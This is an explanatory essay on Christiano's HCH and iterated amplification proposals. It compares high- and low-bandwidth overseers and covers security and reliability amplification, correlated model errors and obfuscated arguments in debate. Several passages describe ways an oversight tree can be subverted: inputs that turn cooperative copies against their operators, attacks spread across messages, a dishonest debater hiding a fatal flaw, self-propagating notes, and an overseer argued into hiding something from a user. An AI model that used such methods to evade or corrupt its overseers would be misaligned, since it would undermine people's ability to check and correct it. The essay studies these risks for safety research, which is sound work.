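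An impoverished judge may expect no trick because there is none, or because the judge knows too little to see it. A reader objected in the comments that people don't normally trust a less informed perspective over their own, and that Christiano hadn't explained why they should do so here. Christiano replied with an example in which a developer becomes convinced that a person who knew little chemistry would expect a certain AI to turn out well. He thinks the developer should be pretty happy with that, although the AI might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have predicted.

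The example is reassuring mainly because chemistry seems to have little to do with noticing that an AI is working against its operators. A limit on reading could remove something more relevant, such as the ability to sense that a long, reasonable-sounding message is steering its reader toward a particular conclusion. The tree and the impoverished judge would both lack that ability, so the judge's approval wouldn't be evidence that the tree can do without it.

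Christiano agreed that a good theory shouldn't produce conclusions about what people would expect if they knew less, and he blamed his definition. A better definition would specify, without referring to any particular judge, when a belief is justified. Philosophers have long worked on similar problems without making the kind of progress he needs, and he saw no immediate way to do better. He did see some use for perspectives with less knowledge, because any proof that an AI is safe would have to leave out some of what people know.

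## High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Christiano is willing to let the tree lose some of the base human's knowledge because he worries about how a long message could affect its reader. Other people who discussed amplification often had in mind an overseer who reads freely. Saunders noticed the confusion and called Christiano's kind of overseer low-bandwidth and the other kind high-bandwidth.

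A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day to handle an input, which can be any request in ordinary language. The overseer reads as much of it as time allows, delegates parts of the work and reads the results. The main requirement is that the overseer is trying to be helpful.

A low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to look only at inputs from a finite set. This limit applies to the answers to subquestions as well as the original question. The overseer can still pass anything on to another copy of itself without looking at it, as in meta-execution. Saunders took two sizes for this set from Christiano, 10⁸ as probably safe and 10³⁰ as probably unsafe, and estimated how much an overseer could see at each size.

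| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Grey pixels, each with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows more words because it is predictable, so each word carries less information than an arbitrary word would. A high-bandwidth overseer who reads 250 words a minute covers 3,750 words in fifteen minutes. At the rate in the first row, that person could face any of about 10^3,000 different texts. That set is also finite, but nobody could check every text in it.

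### Why anyone would want to read less

Christiano calls an input an attack if it makes an otherwise cooperative agent stop cooperating. It might be a misleading philosophical argument, a threat or some strange pattern that happens to derail a human mind. He contrasts attacks with random lapses, such as feeling an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. A large group of his copies can cope with such lapses, because it is very unlikely that more than one copy is having such a day. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would turn all ten against the group.

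A person working alone might never encounter such an argument. Amplification makes this more likely, partly because the copies in the tree together read far more than one person would. Training also searches for whatever the human approves of most, and that search will tend to find the cases where the approval is least reasonable. A model trained to imitate the human inherits the human's weaknesses, so an input that corrupts the person would probably corrupt a good imitation too. Saunders took Christiano to mean that after enough rounds, a high-bandwidth overseer would probably end up corrupted. One corrupted copy may be enough, since it can try to pass the attack on to others.

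Christiano proposed measuring security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the fraction of inputs that are bad. If finding one takes an astronomically long search, nobody will come across one in practice. Security amplification means combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. If that works, attacks should become harder to find with each round.

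### The argument from complexity

Suppose that every question has a complexity, and that a group can answer any question by breaking it into strictly simpler ones until it reaches questions too simple to break down. Christiano calls the complexity of these foundational questions k⁰. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The hope is that kᴬ is greater than k⁰, so that the foundational questions are safe.

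If so, the group can break a question at or above kᴬ into pieces below kᴬ, and none of its members has to read anything dangerous. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. This could fail if some dangerous questions can't be split any further, if splitting them doesn't make them simpler, or if a group of cooperative people still does something uncooperative, as in the savings example.

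The argument needs a definition of complexity. Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random, and that he chooses among all the strategies for doing so that aren't actively evil. He might produce a random string of characters, or think of an event in his life and ask about it. Half the time, he picks a random question, imagines answering it, and chooses one of the subquestions that come up. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this procedure produces the question Q. Then its complexity is

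k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million tries has about 20. A long question that people often ask can be less complex than a short one that hardly anyone would think of.

The definition also covers an attacker with many options. Suppose 1,000 different messages would all work, and each comes up once in a billion tries. Each message has a complexity of about 30 bits, but a random choice among them has a complexity of only about 20 bits, because one of the thousand turns up about once in a million tries. Complexity here measures how much someone has to search to find an attack.

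### When a subquestion is simpler

"When did [a] happen?" could come up while someone is working out whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each question that could lead to it is another way for Christiano's procedure to produce it. If every question has N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the questions that lead to Q′, then

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

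The N is there because the procedure picks one subquestion out of N, and the 2 because it uses this strategy only half the time. Suppose N is 16, and 64 questions, each with a probability of one in a million, lead to "When did [a] happen?" The subquestion then has a probability of at least 64/32 = 2 in a million. This makes it at least twice as likely as each question that led to it, and so at least one bit simpler.

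With 32 such questions, the formula guarantees only that the subquestion is no more complex than they are, and with 8 it allows the subquestion to be two bits more complex. So when N is 16, the subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about the original, leaving someone who sees it with at least 32 (2⁵) equally likely guesses about which question it came from.

This requires the base human to leave out the purpose of a task, which a considerate person would usually explain when delegating it. A question such as "When did the Smoot–Hawley tariff, which my client blames for the Great Depression, become law?" reveals most of the original question, because few other questions would lead to it. Leaving out such context makes the pieces simpler and protects the next copy from whatever was dangerous in the original, but it also hides the purpose of the request, as in the question about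 keeping [process] from being interrupted.

Christiano was sure his definition wasn't right and expected people to find a better one. He suspected that a good version would require any small set of subquestions to have a much larger set of possible sources, so that an attacker couldn't steer the whole computation through a few known questions.

### Three kinds of attack

Christiano's arithmetic only shows that pieces can be simpler. In October 2016 he worked through some examples to see whether smaller pieces would stop real attacks. In one, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". A copy in meta-execution would receive a message such as "the string with list of characters [x]" and ask other copies to turn the characters into words and the words into a description of the meaning. Together, the copies could work out what the sentence means without any of them seeing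 the phrase.

The example is harder to handle if the agent fails when it only thinks of the phrase, since a copy that sees "not playing so…" might guess the rest. Christiano proposes that copies behave partly at random, so that an attacker can't be confident of making them produce any particular odd phrase. If the phrase is common, like "one more", he concedes that little can help.

Splitting up words does little against an argument that is far more convincing than it deserves to be, because somebody still has to judge the argument. Christiano suggests judging it in a more abstract form, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and then having copies review the record of how the group reached its verdict. But an argument might convince the copies at every level of review, so no number of rounds would eliminate this kind of attack. Christiano couldn't construct a plausible example and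 wasn't sure he would call such an argument unreasonable. Still, one could exist if the base human has a blind spot, since every reviewer would share it.

He also considers a question that people answer by intuition in twenty seconds and that nobody can explain any further. Most such intuitions may be fine, but a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make a person panic and answer irrationally. An attacker would then try to arrange the reasoning so that everything depends on that one question.

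When Christiano republished these examples, he added that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

An attack can also be spread over several messages. One writer on HCH argued that it is much harder to convert someone to a worldview in 280 characters than in a book. A reader replied that the 280 characters only have to make the copy ask a question whose answer continues the conversion. The limit therefore has to cover everything a copy has read since it started, not just each message. If a copy reads three messages, each from a set of 10⁸, it can end up in any of 10²⁴ situations.

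### How long it would take to look for attacks

In Christiano's terms, a question with a probability of one in 10⁸ has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one with a probability of one in 10³⁰ has a complexity of about 100 bits. He felt pretty safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not contain an attack, and pretty unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. He had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every known problem.

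People could test the smaller figure directly. Someone who generates a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to reach 10⁸. Christiano suspected that a little deliberate effort would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as choosing questions at random, which would shorten the 50 years to between 18 days and five years. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer. If it did, he thought developers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

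At 10³⁰, the same ten people would need 5 × 10²⁰ years even with the thousandfold gain, so no human search could check the figure that makes Christiano nervous.

Finding no attack in 10⁸ random questions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If there is exactly one attack, and a random question has a one in 10⁸ chance of being it, the chance that all 10⁸ questions miss it is about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes three times as many questions.

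The search is slow because people do it. If a model already imitates the overseer well, someone with access to it could try 1,000 questions a second, or 10⁸ in 28 hours. Developers could do this first, which would help them. But the imitation may not share all of the person's weaknesses and may have others of its own, and Christiano points out that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human.

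Saunders uses the "size of the input set", while Christiano counted random draws, in which common questions come up repeatedly. The two are related because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of one in 10⁸ or more. Christiano's measure selects the most likely questions regardless of length, so it might include a familiar twelve-word sentence and exclude a six-letter nonsense string. Saunders's figures of two arbitrary words and six pixels assume the overseer has to accept every combination, which makes the limit look tighter than Christiano's version requires. Elsewhere, Christiano comes closer to Saunders's picture when he describes an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

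### Replacing the human with a table

If a person can receive only a finite number of inputs, someone could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table that would do the same job. Saunders therefore advises anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do some task to doubt that a low-bandwidth human could do it.

Filling in the table is almost practical for 10⁸ inputs. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 500 years, so a hundred people would need five, and others could then check the entries. With 10³⁰ inputs, the table can exist only in principle. The argument also depends on each copy starting fresh, because a person who remembers earlier questions may answer a repeated one differently. If the person's answers vary at random, the table has to store how often each answer occurs.

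In a low-bandwidth tree, a genius can see only what is in a ten-word message, so they have little chance of noticing something everyone else missed. Their intelligence affects the tree's output only through the entries in the table and the instructions for producing them, and Bob could produce the same entries with a good enough manual.

Dai asked what purpose the human still served. Saunders replied with an example in which a copy sees one word of a sentence, with the rest hidden behind pointers, and has to list the word's possible meanings and send out a question about each. A person who speaks the language can do this after a short briefing, while a programmer would first need a dictionary. Dai found this answer unsatisfying because dictionaries already exist.

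Christiano argued instead that a program that reasons correctly may be hopelessly slow, and that amplification could turn it into something that can compete with other AI systems. He also thought that people working with very small inputs could still express much more than anyone could write as code, though he considered the gain in speed more important. If he is right, the low-bandwidth scheme could be worth running even with no human in it.

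### What the tree gives up

Saunders would say that in the low-bandwidth scheme, humans first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from the explicit reasoning. He doesn't think "learning to reason from humans" is a fair description of this.

A low-bandwidth tree loses some judgment about hard choices, as well as the translator's feel for a sentence. A competent person who reads a summary of the relevant considerations can often decide well without any theory of decision-making, at least if strange cases are rare, and a high-bandwidth tree can use that ability. In a low-bandwidth tree, no copy is allowed to see the whole summary, so someone must work out beforehand how to divide the decision. For philosophical questions, Saunders thinks this may mean specifying a procedure that would find the right theory, which might be easier than finding the theory itself.

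Christiano is more hopeful about recovering what people do by intuition. He played three rounds of a debate game about the contents of a picture. One player might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first might say that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The argument continues until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. He found that the honest player could win quite easily, and took this as strong evidence that a tree could classify pictures by running the same argument in reverse.

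Dai objected that this works only when the judge can understand what distinguishes the categories. An honest player can point to a cat's pointy ears. But people can also tell apart photographs of two similar faces without being able to explain how, and in that case the honest player has no such feature to point to.

For Christiano, the important question is whether a low-bandwidth overseer is still above the threshold for universal reasoning. The answer might depend on how much each copy can read. Copies of the same person might make steady progress when they exchange whole pages but none when they exchange ten words at a time.

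If the impoverished overseer is universal, then the questions below k⁰ form what Christiano calls a core for reasoning. A table of human answers to those questions, used often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. If people are universal, a core certainly exists, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. Finding a small core is much harder. Christiano thought this would be a good problem for researchers interested in the philosophical side of AI, and he expected a core to describe how people go about answering such questions without containing the answers.

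He guessed that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would be easier to analyse and check. The base human's ability would also hardly matter once the system is running, because all the ingenuity would have gone into finding the core.

### Whether low bandwidth can compete

In an exchange with Dai, Hubinger wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, though it would be nice if it worked. He preferred to handle dangerous inputs with "filtered HCH", which, as its name suggests, screens them out. Dai asked whether anyone had written up the case against low bandwidth and whether Christiano agreed with it. Dai recalled that when Christiano last discussed the choice, he was split evenly between the two kinds of overseer.

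Hubinger gave no detailed argument in that exchange, but simple arithmetic supports him in one respect. A 500-word page must be split into at least fifty ten-word pieces for the copies to read all of it, and the copies then need many more messages to work out how the pieces relate. This extra work may matter little if it only makes the tree bigger, but training may fail if handling the pieces requires skills that are harder to learn than the original task, as in the translation example.

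He also expected the human to drop out of the process fairly quickly. Once the model has learned to split questions, it can consult copies of itself without a person directing them, so the base human matters mainly as a teacher in the first few rounds. Developers then need less of that person's time, which makes it cheaper to recruit someone very able. However, habits the model picks up in those rounds may last.

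High bandwidth has practical advantages too. Saunders thought developers could already implement some version of it, without first settling what corrigibility means in detail. If high bandwidth can't solve hard problems, low bandwidth can't either, so it makes sense to test high bandwidth first. He also thought it might work as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited time, or that developers might find ways to make the trained model secure even though the overseer isn't.

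Dai suggested combining the two by having a high-bandwidth tree design the core for a low-bandwidth one, or act as its overseer. This could help if ordinary people are not smart enough to build the core themselves. One objection is that an attack on the high-bandwidth tree might make it produce a core with the attack hidden inside, which could then corrupt the people who check it. Saunders answered that the high-bandwidth tree might not have to be very large. Suppose each copy has a one in 10¹⁷ chance of meeting an attack. In a tree of 10²⁰ copies, about a thousand would meet one. In a tree of 10¹⁵, there is a 99% chance that none would, and that might be enough copies to design the core. Nobody knows the actual chance of an attack or how many copies the design would need, and a deliberate attacker could make the odds much worse.

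### What a more able human adds

With a high-bandwidth overseer, a more able base human helps at every node and in nearly every way that ability helps a person working alone. A physicist can see that a physics question rests on a mistake, a quick reader can take in more of the problem before splitting it, and an experienced negotiator can sense that an offer is a trap without knowing why. Greater ability doesn't remove the vulnerability to attack, though, and there are too many possible texts for anyone to show that even an exceptional person is safe against all of them.

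With a low-bandwidth overseer, the two most important abilities are skill at splitting questions and resistance to manipulation. Skill at splitting questions lowers k⁰, because a better splitter can break down questions that others would have to answer whole. Resistance to manipulation raises kᴬ. If a careful, well-briefed person were safe against 10¹² random questions instead of 10⁸, each copy could see about 40 bits instead of 27, or about fifteen words of English instead of ten. The extra words might be enough to state the purpose of a request.

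Most of the other advantages of a brilliant person disappear, because many people could answer a ten-word question equally well. Brilliant people would be more useful on the team that writes the instructions and tests the entries. The scheme works only if kᴬ stays above k⁰, so replacing the base human with someone who is better at splitting questions but easier to persuade could make it less secure.

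## How errors spread and what a smarter human changes

A more able person at the base might make the tree's answers much more likely to be right without enabling it to solve new kinds of problems. How much more likely depends mostly on whether the copies of that person make the same mistakes and whether they notice one another's.

### A tree in which any mistake is fatal

Suppose a question needs a tree with four levels below the root, in which every node above the bottom level asks three subquestions. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. Assume that every node has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that any one error ruins the final answer. If each node is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all 121 are right is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 89%.

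The same formula gives the size at which a tree's chance of success falls to one half, which is about 69 nodes at an error rate of 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. With three subquestions per node, the less careful person can manage three full levels below the root (40 nodes, with a 67% chance of success) and the more careful one five (364 nodes, 69%). The two might solve exactly the same problems if neither made errors, but without good error correction, the lower error rate alone lets the more careful person solve problems that need larger trees.

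Errors weaken the argument that extra levels can make up for a slow thinker. By Zhu's figures, two extra levels make up for a gap of 20 IQ points in a tree with ten subquestions per node, but they also multiply the number of nodes by 100. To keep the same chance of success, the slower person would have to make one hundredth as many mistakes per node, and there is no reason to expect that.

The assumption that every mistake ruins the final answer is pessimistic. In the tournament for the largest of 1,000 numbers, most errors don't affect the result, because most matches don't involve the largest number. A long proof is closer to the worst case, because one false step can invalidate it.

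### What a vote removes

Reliability amplification uses majority voting to try to correct rare failures. If three copies answer each question, a node fails only when at least two of them are wrong. If each copy errs independently 1% of the time, a node fails about 0.03% of the time, and the tree of 121 nodes succeeds 96% of the time.

Copies of one person are unlikely to err independently. If that person believes that "biannual" means every two years, all three copies will misread a contract in the same way, and voting won't correct the mistake. Suppose half of the 1% consists of shared errors, so that all copies make the same mistake on 0.5% of questions, and each copy also makes independent errors on 0.5%. Voting removes almost all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the tree succeeds about 54% of the time. Using a thousand voters instead of three would add less than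 one percentage point. A better human with a 0.1% shared error rate and the same independent error rate would raise success to about 88%.

| Copies per question | Independent slips | Shared errors | Success with 121 nodes | Nodes at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | none | 30% | 69 |
| 1 | 0.1% | none | 89% | 690 |
| 3 | 1% | none | 96% | 2,300 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54% | 136 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 88% | 640 |

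When half the errors are shared, voting only about doubles the size of a tree that has even odds of success, from 69 nodes to 136. Replacing the human with a smarter one then multiplies that size by nearly five.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, a vote of 11 is right 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that when small language models answered hard science questions, voting lowered accuracy on most of them. Using two quick tests to decide which questions to vote on didn't prevent the drop. If the person were right 60% of the time instead, adding copies would raise accuracy, so on hard questions a modest difference in ability can decide whether voting helps or hurts.

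### When parents catch mistakes

The copy that asked a question may notice that the answer is wrong. If a helper reports that a litre of water dissolves 3.6 grams of salt, a copy that has made brine will know the figure is far too low and ask again. Suppose each copy corrects a fixed share of the wrong answers it receives, never makes a right answer wrong, and still makes its own mistakes 1% of the time. If it corrects half of the wrong answers, the tree of 121 nodes succeeds 88% of the time instead of 30%, though the success rate falls towards 23% as more levels are added. If it corrects 70%, the success rate is 96% with 121 nodes and never falls below 92%. At 90%, the success rate stays near 98.6% however deep the tree gets.

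Each node has three helpers who might pass a mistake up to it. If it misses more than one in three of these mistakes, they build up faster than the copies remove them. If it misses fewer, most are removed on the way up. With ten subquestions per node, the copies would have to catch nine in ten. Near this threshold, a small difference in how many mistakes a person catches greatly changes the success rate. In a very deep tree with three subquestions per node, catching 60% of mistakes gives a success rate of 53%, while catching 70% gives 92%.

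Shared errors spoil this calculation too, because the checker is a copy of the same person. A parent that also thinks "biannual" means every two years won't question an answer that relies on that meaning. The parent has some advantage, since it knows what the answer is for and can compare it with the other answers it received, but it probably catches a much smaller share of shared errors than of careless slips.

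### How reliable the base human has to be at the start

Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification is more elaborate than a majority vote because many requests have no single right answer. If there are 99 good plans and one bad one, three copies picking at random will usually propose three different plans, so counting identical answers can't identify the bad one. In his method, three copies talk for a while and each propose an action. Each copy then marks every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. When one copy has gone bad, the method helps only if the other two recognise each other's good proposals better than chance.

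In the best case, a three-way vote reduces a failure rate r to about 3r². Amplification raises the failure rate, because an answer that depends on many calls fails more often than any one of them. Suppose each round makes an answer depend on 100 calls, and a failure in any of them spoils it. If a helper fails once in 100,000 calls, about one answer in 1,000 is spoiled, and the vote reduces this to three in a million, which is below the helper's original failure rate. If a helper fails once in 10,000 calls, about one answer in 100 is spoiled, and the vote reduces this only to three in 10,000. That is three times the original rate, and each further round raises it again.

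The break-even point in this example is one failure in 30,000 calls. With five voters instead of three, it rises to about one in 3,000. Two people on opposite sides of the break-even point would produce completely different results over many rounds, even if they differed little in intelligence. Christiano considers the condition plausible but not certain, and thinks cascading failures could make the whole approach fail if reliability amplification works badly.

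The method also leaves copies less time to think about the problem, because they spend part of their hour comparing proposals. A quick thinker can therefore do more checking. The method assumes that all three copies are about equally capable. If the bad one is much cleverer than the other two, it can persuade them or propose something whose flaw they can't see. Copies of one person meet this condition, but a trained helper that has become more capable than its overseer may not.

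All of this concerns random failures. Voting can't help against an attack, so Christiano's approach also needs security amplification. Shared errors also require working around the person's weakness, even when nobody is attacking. The tree could answer the same question using three different sets of subquestions, in the hope that the person's blind spot affects only one of them.

### How often models share their mistakes

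In practice, models trained to stand in for the human would fill most of the nodes, and models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since some wrong options tempt people as well as models. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and more accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

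Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree 91% of the time, they are about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so their score is about 0.5. The researchers compared each model only with models from other developers, to avoid pairing models that are copies or descendants of one another, and the score still rose with accuracy.

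The same work shows how shared errors affect a judge. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, credited 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's received higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A copy checking another copy's work is an extreme case of this similarity.

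These comparisons involve different models, while the nodes of HCH are more like repeated attempts by one model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of one model, Qwen3, eight times on each problem, with and without letting it reason before answering. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if five of eight attempts are wrong, with three giving one wrong answer and two giving another, then 8 of the 20 ordered pairs of wrong attempts match, and the measure is 0.4.

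Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On 500 mathematics problems, it went from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. Several of the ten differences are too uncertain to mean much alone, so the evidence is that they all point the same way. Reasoning also made errors rarer, as the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over all the comparisons. The two effects roughly cancelled on the mathematics problems, where voting recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried weighting each vote by how confident the model seemed, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain majority vote.

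If a smarter person resembles a model that thinks for longer, their copies will make fewer mistakes, but a larger fraction of those mistakes will be shared. The tree's accuracy depends on how common shared errors are overall. Suppose the total error rate falls from 1% to 0.3%, while the shared fraction rises from half to two thirds. Shared errors then fall from 0.5% to 0.2% of questions, and the success rate of a 121-node tree with three voters rises from 54% to about 78%. If the smarter person only avoided careless slips, the tree would gain almost nothing, because voting already removes those.

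Mixing different models or people doesn't seem to be an easy fix for shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so someone able to recognise it would have scored far higher than the vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

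*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much repeated votes are worth. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, then N votes are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. The work tested the obvious remedy on competition mathematics by telling different voters to use different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards. These changes moved the score by about two points at most, while switching to a stronger model, right on 69% of single attempts instead of 61%, was worth eight. That counts against the hope that three different routes to an answer would avoid a blind spot, at least when the routes differ only in their instructions. It also favours spending effort on a better node over spending it on a cleverer vote.

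Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions whose answers are easy to mark, and people's errors might be more independent of one another than models' errors are. But human checkers also make systematic errors, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can undermine methods meant to let people supervise more capable systems.

### Errors in the questions the tree happens to ask

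A person's error rate depends on which questions they get. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that humans are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which. If ε is 1%, humans could be wrong on 10,000 of a million typical questions. A tree with 121 nodes could ask only questions from those 10,000, because the copies choose what to ask, and training may favour whichever choices lead to approved answers. An error rate measured on typical questions is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on the unusual questions that a trained system learns to ask.

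One proposed remedy is an extra rule for debates. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may overrule the human's answers to any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. Alice wins only if her argument survives whatever Bob overrules. A commenter thought this could be far too strict, because the answers that bear on one hard question may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and Bob could overrule every one of them. The commenter also asked how to measure ε for questions with no known answers. One reply was to have more expert people take more time over some questions and see how often the ordinary answers differ from theirs. A more able base human lowers ε, so Bob can overrule fewer answers and more true arguments survive.

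### Errors that no copy can locate

A careful copy can distrust an answer and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. They ran debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An honest debater says it has prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factors smaller than some number X and none larger than X, choosing X so that each half of the claim is equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that one half is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise answer that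 the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different, but they could find no such difference in the physics arguments.

They also give a recipe that works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. Supporting each of them in the same way with another statement gives four claims, and still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it. A sound argument with 1,024 steps looks almost the same when a critic insists that it must contain a mistake.

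In HCH and iterated amplification, if the helpers can't answer some of the subquestions, their replies can mislead the top copy as deception would, even though nobody intends to deceive. For example, if the top copy asks one helper whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X and another whether it has one above X, both may honestly reply "probably not", and the top copy may conclude that RSA-2048 has no factors. Voting doesn't help, because every copy lacks the same information. Checking doesn't help much either, because each reply is reasonable on its own.

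In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the largest disagreement over any bottom-level claim was between near certainty and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A judge who is wrong one time in a hundred can't reliably make such fine distinctions. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to turn up a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

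When a debate has to make sense to a layperson, the argument can become enormous, because experts rely on concepts and intuitions that a layperson lacks. In HCH the people at the bottom of the tree are copies of the base human, so a physicist's tree can stop at claims that a physicist recognises as true. That makes the argument much shorter, with fewer steps where a flaw could go unnoticed. Outside their own experience, the physicist is in the same position as the layperson.

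In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) reply with a form of debate in which one AI assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. Their proof, corrected since an earlier version, shows that an honest AI can win without using much more computation than its opponent, provided that sound arguments don't depend on very exact probabilities.

### Ideas that spread by persuading copies

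Copies in a large tree tend to pass on the advice, summaries and ways of approaching a problem that they find convincing. Christiano describes this as selection pressure on the patterns that travel through the group, and he worries that some patterns could become powerful agents that pursue their own ends. Even if nobody has bad intentions, this selection favors the versions of a note that get repeated most, whether or not they are true.

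Suppose each copy that meets an idea passes it on to 1.1 others on average. After 50 steps, one instance has become about 117. If the average is 0.9, the number of instances falls to about half a percent of where it started. A single sentence might raise the average from 0.9 to 1.1, such as "Copies who ignored this advice went wrong, so include it in every question you send." That sentence could appear in a helpful warning or a superstition. The self-reproducing answer that cousin_it described is the extreme case, in which everyone who reads the message passes it on.

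In weak HCH, an idea disappears when no copy repeats it. In strong HCH, a persuasive note in the shared memory can reach thousands of copies at once and outlast the copy that wrote it. Ideas also spread more easily because the copies are identical. An argument that persuades one copy in a given situation will probably persuade the rest, whereas in a human organisation some people find the argument silly and stop repeating it.

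Christiano thinks this problem can probably be solved by applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups as well as to individuals. He says the biggest thing missing is tools for analysing it, and that he finds the subject complicated and confusing. His optimism is reasonable for ideas that take hold by chance, since a second group that hasn't encountered the idea can outvote the first. It is harder to justify for ideas that appeal to something permanent in the person, because the second group would be open to them too.

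### Whether a cleverer human is safer

A smarter human seems clearly better at limiting ordinary errors. They make fewer mistakes and catch more of their helpers' mistakes. For example, they are more likely to notice that a summary contradicts itself, or that a note includes an unexplained instruction to repeat it. They also need fewer levels, so there are fewer nodes where errors can occur. In a tree near the point where mistakes begin to accumulate, even a small improvement in catching them could help more than any amount of extra computation.

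A smarter human may be persuaded by arguments that a less capable one couldn't follow. For example, an overseer might encounter a forty-step argument for hiding something from the user in a special case. An overseer who gets lost at step six may keep to the rule against this, but one who follows all forty steps may miss a subtle mistake in any of them and act on the conclusion. A tree of very capable copies is also more likely to produce such arguments in its own work, without an outside attacker.

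This protects the less clever person only if they keep to the rule. A copy that can't judge an argument will naturally ask other copies whether it is sound. Those copies will split it into pieces, find that each piece seems fine, and answer yes, so the first copy's failure to understand the argument no longer protects it. The person's willingness to refuse a conclusion because it is alarming, even when they can't fault the reasoning, matters more than their intelligence, and a clever person can have it too.

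Low-bandwidth oversight removes most of the extra risk from using a smarter human, along with much of the benefit, because nobody can present a forty-step argument to a single copy in ten words. Measurements of shared errors in models are weak evidence about this risk, because the models were answering fixed questions and nobody was trying to persuade them.

With a smarter base human, fewer people can find the mistakes that remain. If copies of a leading physicist share a misconception about their own field, perhaps a dozen people outside the tree could point it out, and the developers may not know who they are. Many more people could point out a misconception shared by copies of an average person.

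## Experiments with humans as the nodes

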